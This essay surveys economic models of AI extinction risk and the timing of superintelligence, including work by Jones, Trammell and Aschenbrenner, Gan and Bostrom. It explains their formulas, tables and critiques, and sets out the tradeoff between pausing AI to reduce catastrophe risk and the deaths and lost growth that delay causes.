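But supporters of a pause want to hold back only frontier AI, while safety research, law and public understanding keep advancing. Ord calls this differential progress and treats it as a separate question. He suggests that speeding up moral and institutional progress might be good even if speeding up everything would be bad, and that it might be right to delay some science and technology.

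*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* recommends an answer to Ord by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. They argue that faster progress often makes humanity less likely to ever destroy itself, partly because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is nearly 10% over 50 years but about 5% over 25. They also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety.

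This argument works well for a danger that lasts as long as the stage does, such as a standoff between nuclear powers, but less well for a danger that comes from a single step, such as launching the first superintelligence. Humanity would face that step once, whenever it came, and arriving sooner would leave less time to prepare. If superintelligence could end the nuclear standoff, though, each year spent preparing would also prolong the risk of nuclear war.

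## Charles Jones's model of growth against extinction risk

Bostrom counts so many possible future people that the incomes of people alive today hardly affect his conclusion. Most defenders of AI care a lot about those incomes, and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, starts from them in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He asks how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for becoming much richer, and answers with the standard tools economists use to value income and safety.

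### What a year of life is worth

To compare income with survival, Jones needs a dollar value for life. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes around $40,000 a year in Jones's figures, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. A typical person would therefore give up roughly 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year.

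Now suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, people should keep using the AI as long as

δ × v < g

Jones sets g at 10%, a very optimistic assumption about AI, since the American economy has grown by about 2% a year per person for 150 years. If the risk is 1% a year, the loss is 6% (1% × 6), less than the 10% gain, so people should continue with AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and they should stop immediately. The size of the population and the discount rate make no difference, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

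Even at a 1% risk, people shouldn't use the AI forever. As they get richer, they benefit less from each extra dollar, while their lives become better and therefore more valuable. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss from the risk equals the gain from growth, and people should stop using the AI.

### How quickly extra income loses its value

How soon people reach that point depends on how sharply marginal utility diminishes. Economists describe this with a number called gamma (γ). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to her if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3.

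This sounds like a technicality, but it makes an enormous difference. Put welfare on a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, and let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. Jones's assumptions then give:

Welfare with gamma 1 = 6 + ln(c)

Welfare with gamma 2 = 7 − 1/c

With gamma 1, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 to welfare, without limit. With gamma 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and welfare never gets above 7. Unlimited wealth would then make the average American only a sixth better off than she is now, so she has little reason to risk her life for it.

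| At a 1% yearly risk and 10% growth | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of using the AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Rise in consumption | 55-fold | 57% | 27% |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

With gamma at 1, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. But even in this case, the gamble raises average welfare only slightly. It gives a two-thirds chance of a welfare level of 10 and a one-third chance of 0, for an average of 6.7, compared with 6 for leaving the AI off.

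Economists disagree about the right value of gamma, but estimates between 1 and 2 are common. If gamma is 1.5, people would accept a total extinction risk of about 8% to use the AI for about eight years, which would more than double their consumption.

The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. If gamma is 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption. A 2% yearly risk of death would be as bad for her as losing 5% of her consumption, so she should accept a gamble that the average American should refuse. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that poorer countries might tolerate more risk for this reason. That assumes AI would raise poor people's incomes as fast as everyone else's, and a subsistence farmer who never uses AI would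 have no reason to accept the risk.

Jones also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. If so, they could sincerely believe they were helping everyone while taking a risk that most people would reject.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's simple model, AI only makes people richer. He then builds a more complex model in which AI can also make them live longer. People either adopt AI permanently or never do, and adopting it carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Jones calculates the highest risk that would be worth accepting, rather than guessing the actual risk.

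Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. For gamma 2, the total value of the future is

W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

Here g is the growth rate, which is 2% without AI, and r combines the discount rate with birth and death rates. The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone were infinitely rich, and the second is what people lose because they aren't. Without AI, W is 350 − 25, or 325. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1 − 325/W, where W is now the value with AI if extinction doesn't happen.

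| What AI does | W | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raises growth to 10% | 342 | 4.9% |
| Makes consumption infinite at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| Raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | 458 | 29% |

Infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth, because both bring people close to the same ceiling on utility. If gamma is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust low values of gamma when the gains are this large.

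Longer life matters much more than higher income because its value doesn't hit the ceiling. A person's tenth car adds little to her welfare, but her tenth extra year can be as good as her first. Jones says deaths prevented by medicine are "in the same units" as deaths caused by AI. Halving the death rate lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the number of discounted years ahead from 50 (1/0.02) to about 67 (1/0.015). A 25% risk of losing everything would cancel that gain. If AI halved the death rate without speeding up growth, the highest acceptable risk would still be about 26%.

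So the moral case for hurrying depends far more on medicine than on productivity. That supports Barnett, whose argument centers on medical progress, and weakens arguments that rely on forecasts of economic growth. But the medical progress has to be dramatic. Halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy to 200 years. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the highest acceptable extinction risk would be about 10%. Even curing cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most people who escaped cancer would die of something else fairly soon.

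These figures come from the working paper. Jones (2024) published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in *American Economic Review: Insights* that December. He seems to have become more cautious about accepting risk for growth alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of slides summarizing the article, gives the highest acceptable risk as "2% or less" for gamma 2 or 3, where the working paper had 4.9% and 1.9%. The slides still give 33% for gamma 1, and about 25% for gamma 3 if AI halves the death rate.

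### Patience and the missing option to wait

Bostrom's argument treats caring more about the distant future as a reason for caution. In Jones's model, the effect depends on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate until r is 0.55% without AI, and considers an AI that makes consumption infinite. If the AI doesn't lengthen lives, the highest acceptable extinction risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when gamma is 2, because people would be risking a more valuable future. If it also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

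Part of that 91% comes from a quirk of the model, in which births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. Jones therefore checks a simpler case with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan there doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this.

This is compatible with Bostrom's argument because the two compare different choices. Jones's planner has to adopt AI now or never, so refusing it leaves every future generation with shorter lives. Bostrom compares adopting AI now with adopting it later, and future generations get the longer lives either way. The island example at the start showed the same difference between a pause and a permanent stop.

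The model's most serious limit is that it treats AI as a now-or-never choice, when most people who want to slow AI are asking for time. Suppose AI carries a 3% risk, low enough to pass every test in the table above. With the original discount rate and gamma 2, waiting a year would still be better if it lowered the risk to less than about 2.9%, provided AI only speeds up growth. If AI also halves the death rate, waiting has to lower the risk to less than about 2.4%, because people would die during the delay whom AI would have saved. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further, and says that calculations like his apply after that. In Bostrom's 2026 model, the choice is when to launch AI.

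Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a six-month pause to Jones's simple model. He assumes that AI would bring 30% growth and that the pause would lower the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays growth. It helps only when extra income keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the larger amount. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but he later found an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing is better in more cases.

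Houlden also makes the useful change of letting the economy grow by 2% a year when the AI is off. Jones's simple model has no growth without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. With gamma close to 1 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, this change cuts the time people should use AI from 37 years to 15.

### How far to trust the numbers

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". The answer is also sensitive to the value of life relative to consumption. In a later paper he puts average American consumption at about $56,000 instead of $40,000, still with a life worth $10 million. A year of life would then be worth about 4.5 years' consumption, a 2% risk would cost 9% of a year's consumption instead of 12%, and people should narrowly choose to continue. The US Department of Transportation now values a life at more than $13 million, which would bring the value of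 a year of life back to about 6 years' consumption. Because the model's recommendation can switch between full speed and a complete stop depending on which of these figures is used, it can't settle much by itself.

The maximum acceptable risks in the richer model are more informative, because readers can compare them with their own estimates. The median AI researcher in the survey cited earlier put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10%. In the model, that risk is too high to accept if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if AI also doubles their lifespans and waiting is impossible. Christiano's estimate of 50% if AI is developed at full speed is too high in either case when gamma is 2 and the discount rate is the original one.

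In Jones's model, a disaster that is certain to kill a tenth of humanity is also as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, so a contractualist like Frick, who looks at people's prospects in advance, might find it natural to treat them as equally bad. But many people think extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or to have children. Jones acknowledges this and says it could justify accepting less risk.

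### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much making it safer is worth. He begins with covid, a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. The United States lost about 4% of its output in 2020 as people stayed home to avoid it. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. But money spent on safety might not achieve anything, so Jones multiplies three quantities to get the best level of spending relative to consumption:

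effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Jones first uses deliberately low figures. He assumes that the risk is 1% and that a 1% increase in spending would cut it by 0.01% of its current level, which gives an effectiveness of 0.01. The average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, so the result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

The best level of safety spending is much higher in his full model. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output on safety would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

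Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but exactly zero in a third of them, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. For example, if the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, any spending would be wasteful. These results give no weight to future generations. If people also cared about one future generation the size of the present one, the best level in the main case would be 29.5% of output.

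According to Gilson (2026), 1% of American output is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones thinks the right amount to spend on reducing AI risk is far above what anyone is spending. He compares the race between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what seems best for itself and all of them end up worse off. A company that believes its rivals will race anyway may think everyone is slightly safer if it races too. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the money on safety research.

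The same prices can be applied to a pause. The imaginary three-year pause in the section on AI's measured gains cost 4% of one year's output, or about $3,400 for each American. At $10 million a life, that would be worth paying if the pause lowered each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.034 percentage points, or about one in 2,900. But deaths from slower medical progress count at the same price. If waiting killed 340,000 Americans, or 0.1% of the population, those deaths would cancel out a 0.1-percentage-point drop in the risk. Deaths caused by delay could therefore be a strong objection to a pause, even though lost output alone is a weak one if the pause makes AI even slightly safer.

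Others besides Jones have found that large spending to reduce catastrophic risk is justified without counting distant generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on arguments like Bostrom's, which would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that large investments in safety are worthwhile, and that in some cases a rational person would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

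### Can faster growth make extinction less likely?

Jones assumes that humanity would be safe without AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that this kind of assumption creates a tradeoff between growth and safety that usually doesn't exist. Nuclear weapons and engineered germs already threaten us, and halting technological progress would leave us exposed to them indefinitely.

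Suppose we add to Jones's model a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI kills everyone, and that successful AI would remove this danger. With gamma at 2 and an AI that otherwise only raises growth, the highest acceptable risk from AI roughly doubles, from 4.9% to 9.6%. If AI wouldn't remove the danger, the figure hardly changes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point that faster progress shortens the dangerous stages holds only if the yearly risk eventually falls toward zero. If it never does, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast progress is. Going back wouldn't help either. If the world kept returning to 1924, the yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again and again, and one of them would probably end in catastrophe.

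Speed could help if safety lies ahead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it might, because people buy more safety as they get richer. Economists have described a similar pattern for pollution, called a Kuznets curve. Pollution can rise as a country industrializes, then fall once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about another increase in income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the risk of extinction could follow the same kind of curve.

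This depends on diminishing marginal utility, as Jones's results do. If gamma is 2, giving up 1% of consumption hurts half as much once people are twice as rich, so they should tolerate only about half as much yearly risk. If they would tolerate 0.4% a year at today's income, and income grows by 2% a year, the total risk over all future time is about 18%. If income grows by 4%, they become cautious sooner, and the total is about 10%. If it stops growing, they keep tolerating 0.4% a year, and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. If gamma is 1, giving up 1% of consumption hurts the rich as much as the poor, so growth does much less to make people careful.

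A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate may be high. Slowing growth below that rate would make people both poorer and less safe.

The argument depends on several conditions, and frontier AI does not fit some of them well. One is that all progress speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. Humanity has some chance of surviving forever at the original speed, but none at the higher one. The real world could resemble this example if AI systems improve faster while laws and safety research keep their old pace.

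Another condition is that somebody chooses safety as people get richer. A commenter on an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may do so however rich they are. Companies in Jones's prisoner's dilemma have a similar reason to take risks their customers wouldn't choose. Growiec and Prettner add that wealth may come too late to help if AI systems' values become fixed before people recognize the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed can raise the total risk if policy is bad enough.

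Launching the first superintelligence would be a single dangerous step, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare risks of that type to rounds of Russian roulette. If each round is equally dangerous whenever it happens, playing the rounds faster doesn't change the chance of dying, but stopping avoids the remaining rounds.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company whose systems are dangerous both to create and to keep running. Slowing down prolongs the danger from systems already in use, so it helps only if researchers learn how to make later systems safer. In Gan's main scenario, which relies on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, going at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. If the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then catches up on development, the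 chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. That result requires safety research to be at least moderately productive, and nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the danger.

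## Nick Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

Jones's planner has to adopt AI now or never. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) allows for waiting and tries to work out how long a wait would be best for people alive today, a problem he left open in 2003. He counts only their interests, setting aside the impersonal view that had led him to put safety far ahead of speed.

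Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. Surgery could kill her, but without it she can expect to live only a few months. She could wait for a more skillful surgeon, but she might have a fatal heart attack first. Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, which he thinks is misleading because it suggests that people who refuse to play are safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die without a dramatic medical advance.

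This comparison captures the basic tradeoff, since both acting and waiting can cause deaths. But the heart patient has months to live, while the average person in Bostrom's model has 40 years. She also decides only for herself. Launching superintelligence would be more like operating on eight billion people at once, most of them fairly healthy, and either curing or killing them all.

### The 97% figure

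Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

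(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

The figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would stop people from aging. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would fall to 33%. If there were a 10% chance that it stopped aging and a 90% chance that it added only 20 years, people would have an average of 194 years left to live after a successful launch, and the cut-off would be 79%.

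The calculation also treats death as the worst possible result. Some critics pointed out that a failed launch could instead leave people in permanent servitude, to an AI or to whoever controlled it. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the successful version would be good, the cut-off would be 49%.

Bostrom told a critic that it would be misleading to read him as saying that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise. It leaves out people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, the unequal interests of old and young, future generations and the possibility of waiting. He writes that the whole analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the working paper he calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if someone developed superintelligence reasonably soon, but in the online version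 of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he calls this only "plausible" and asks readers not to fixate on the numbers.

### How long to wait

If safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time, it may be worth waiting. Bostrom gives the best waiting time as

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The symbols mean:

- t* is the number of years to wait.
- p₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch happens today.
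- m₀ is the share of people who die each year before the launch.
- m₁ is the share who die each year after a successful launch.
- r is how quickly safety research lowers the catastrophe probability. If the probability falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).

If the formula gives zero or a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the catastrophe probability falls by 10% of its current level each year, r is 0.105 and (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) is about 5.37. At an initial risk of 20%, the number inside the logarithm is 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, which divided by r gives a delay of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. At an initial risk of 50%, the same calculation gives 9.4 years.

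The effect of a one-year wait shows why the answers differ so much. The wait lowers a 50% risk of catastrophe to 45%, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime. Each person's chance of living to see a successful launch therefore rises from 50% to 53.6% (0.975 × 0.55). At an initial risk of 10%, the same wait lowers that chance from 90% to 88.7%. The formula amounts to launching once the probability of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or 18.6% in this example.

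| Yearly fall in the catastrophe probability | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger, and if it is extremely slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. As in Gan's model, the result depends on how productive safety research is.

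One critic objected that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that with a million or a billion years the model would nearly always recommend an immediate launch. Bostrom admitted that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. But the critic was wrong about the effect on waiting, because a longer life after launch increases what people lose from a failed launch as well as from delay. If people lived forever after a successful launch (m₁ = 0), the wait at a 50% initial risk would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1.

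### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one at a time. The table shows how each changes the best wait when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also making life after the launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
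| Also making people averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In the basic model, discounting the future makes people more cautious, because most of the benefit from a launch lies centuries away while the danger is immediate. If the launch also makes life much better, discounting can lead people to launch earlier, because they are impatient for the better life to begin. For example, when life becomes twice as good and the initial risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

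The better life would be after superintelligence, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching immediately if the risk were above about 34%. A better future also makes it more important to reach it safely, and above that level people would gain more from the falling risk than they would lose by waiting.

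Bostrom's model adjusts mildly for risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so Bostrom makes each extra year count for a little less than the one before. He uses a gamma of 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life. Jones used gammas between 1 and 3, but applied them to income. With Bostrom's gamma, someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and about 102 more years. Many people would refuse that too, so the model may understate how cautious they are.

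Even with this adjustment, the model's optimal launch time carries a very high risk. In the last row of the table, the probability of catastrophe at launch is 17.9% in one case and 20.6% in the other.

### How quickly people are really dying

The yearly death rate, m₀, looks much too high. The following check isn't in Bostrom's paper.

Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing 1 by the 40 years an average person has left. That would be right if everyone faced the same risk of death each year for life. With a world population of 8.2 billion, it implies about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. The actual share of people who die each year is about 0.76% (170,000 × 365 ÷ 8.2 billion). Most people are fairly young, so most of their deaths are decades away. At 2.5% a year, 22% of people alive today would die within ten years, compared with about 8% at current rates.

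Using 0.76% in the formula lowers the catastrophe probability at which it is best to launch from 18.6% to 6.1%. If the initial risk is 20%, the wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years. If it is 50%, the wait rises from 9.4 years to about 20.

These waits are a little too long, because the death rate of people alive now will rise as they age, and the best time to launch depends on the death rate at that time. If the rate reached 1% a year in about nine years, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to 8%, which would also take about nine years. That is still more than ten times as long as Bostrom's 8 months.

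The correction matters less if people discount the future and expect it to be better. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, Bostrom's figure gives no wait at a 20% initial risk, while 0.76% gives about two and a half years. At a 50% initial risk, using 0.76% lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to about 11.

Bostrom considers what happens if the death rate doubles or falls almost to zero around the time superintelligence becomes possible, but he starts from a rate of 2.5% each time, and none of his appendices compare that rate with today's. One online critic came close to identifying this problem, complaining that the model suited someone over 60 with cancer better than the whole population.

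### A pause at the last moment

The basic model assumes that somebody could launch superintelligence today. Nobody can, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two periods. In the first, researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, a developer has a capable enough system but hasn't yet deployed it widely.

He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the second period. Researchers could test the real system, watch it fail under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would then slow down. In one of his eight scenarios, the second period begins immediately, and a system with an initial risk of 20% would become safer as follows:

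| Time after the system exists | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Later years | 2% | Falls slowly |

The best pause here is 1.3 years, just long enough to complete the two productive stages and roughly halve the risk. Waiting another year would lower the risk by only about half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people would die. The best pause would be under four months if the initial risk were 5%, and 6.3 years if it were 80% or more.

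The model also implies that hurrying to reach this stage can be worthwhile. In another scenario, a system with an initial risk of 20% is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If developers could go faster, they should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which would launch it 3.7 years sooner than building it on the normal schedule and releasing it at once. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would therefore save most of a pause for the end, since a pause today would use up time when researchers could study only weaker systems.

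This is a good argument for pausing late, provided that developers actually pause. If they hurry but competition then forces them to launch immediately, the risk is 20%, compared with about 15.5% if they had taken the full five years. Launching early would still be better at Bostrom's death rate, because so many people would die during those five years, but slightly worse at today's actual death rate. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company may be only a few months ahead of its rivals, which might not leave time for the pause he recommends.

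The model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch. If the finished system could escape from the laboratory, or thieves could copy it, the pause would be dangerous too. Gan's model includes this kind of danger, which weakens the case for rushing to build a system in order to study it. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption. Researchers would plausibly learn faster from the real system, but the 70% and 25% rates are illustrative.

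The best length of the pause also depends on the death rate during it. If weaker AI helped people make biological weapons or set off wars and the death rate doubled, the 1.3-year pause would shrink to under seven months. If a treatment for aging arrived without superintelligence, the best pause would be longer. In the scenario that begins with a finished system, a fall in the death rate to 1/1,400 lengthens the best pause at a 50% risk from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 years at the lower discount rate of 1.5%.

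Critics objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is, though the odds would change his answer considerably. Others asked why he ignored preserving people's brains for later revival, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Bostrom replied that progress in either field would make it best to wait longer. He thinks existing preservation methods have a decent chance of working, but hardly anyone uses them. Longevity research has been slow, and AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late.

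### Launching when the tests look good

Developers may not know how dangerous their system is, so Bostrom adds safety tests to one version of his model. The developers begin by treating seven initial risk levels, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time.

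These tests are weak because a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. They can still distinguish terrible systems from fairly safe ones, and they let developers decide as they go instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In the scenario from the table, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster later progress, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Developers are better off with the tests in both cases. But the tests help only if developers and governments delay systems that fail, which the model assumes they will do.

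### Whose interests count most

The best date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so she loses very little by waiting another year. But an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year should want to launch immediately at any risk below about 36%, if safety research lowers that risk by 10% a year. Poor and unhappy people also have more reason to risk an early launch than people whose lives are going well.

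Bostrom considers giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. He thinks this would favor an earlier launch, since many of the worst off are old, sick or poor. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

Someone could object that old people aren't badly off in the relevant sense, because they have already had long lives. Bostrom replies with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doubts that being younger gives the 10-year-old a stronger claim to it. On this view, what matters is how long a person's whole life will be, and both will die at 30 without the dose.

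Bostrom also discusses the idea that a life is like a cup, full after about 70 years, so that more years add little. If this were right, the best launch date would be much later, because young people would have the most to lose from a failed launch and old people would gain little from a successful one. Bostrom suspects that the idea appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites evidence that many old people want more time, even in poor health. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

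Bostrom thinks that concern for family has roughly offsetting effects on the conflict between generations. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may prefer an earlier one for hers. This seems doubtful when the risk is high, because many grandparents would refuse to extend their own lives by endangering a child, and few would want a child to take such a risk for them.

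### How a pause can backfire

Governments can't simply choose a launch date. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse.

Four of them could happen even if nobody pauses:

- If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, they may stop listening to the people who gave them.
- A campaign could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race between countries.
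- Some campaigners could become violent, or the issue could become too polarized for sensible policy.
- AI companies and their supporters could close ranks, play down the danger and push safety researchers aside.

Five more involve a badly timed or badly designed pause:

- A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again.
- Poor rules could produce paperwork and slow useful products without making anyone safer.
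- Research could go underground or move to less careful companies and countries.
- An exemption for national security could shift AI work to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup.
- An international agreement could lead some countries to cheat, or to start a conflict by accusing others of cheating.

The last five could happen even if the pause holds:

- It could cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over limited resources.
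- It could prolong other dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced.
- Enforcing it could require a powerful system of control and push the world toward totalitarianism.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. In an extreme case, superintelligence could eventually run on consumer hardware that nobody could control.
- A pause meant to be brief could become permanent.

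Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, so the length of the list isn't strong evidence against a pause. He also mentions possible benefits of campaigning, such as more money for safety research. Some of the dangers are unlikely to occur together, since a pause that people regard as pointless is unlikely to last forever. Others could arise without a pause, because countries might race to build military AI anyway.

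A delay could become permanent because people put off unpleasant things repeatedly, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water in another minute. Bostrom adds that each generation of leaders might have its own good reasons to wait. Under his model, the time to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, so if safety research keeps making progress, running the model again next year gives a shorter wait. A critic was therefore not quite right to suspect that following the model would also mean delaying forever, on the grounds that it would produce the same recommendation each time somebody ran it.

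Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to do extra safety work. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the dangers he lists, especially if it grew out of a political movement that treated superintelligence as shameful. A worldwide ban could stop research from moving abroad, but if it became permanent, no country would be left to continue the work. He is more open to an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a short time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers are idle.

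### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Bostrom has influenced his thinking about AI more than almost anyone, but he is angry about this paper. He points out that Bostrom helped to found the tradition of caring about the distant future and has now published an argument that gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom states this limit clearly, but Häggström calls the statement "a kind of deniability clause". If critics call the conclusion reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

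The charge of evasion is a bit unfair, because the paper's subtitle includes "existing people" and Bostrom explains the restriction before he introduces the model. But he states his surgery comparison and his "swift to harbor" slogan without that restriction, and people are likely to remember those parts. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced the abstract, which contains both. The abstract describes the analysis as "person-affecting", but readers who don't know the term could easily miss that the analysis excludes everyone not yet born.

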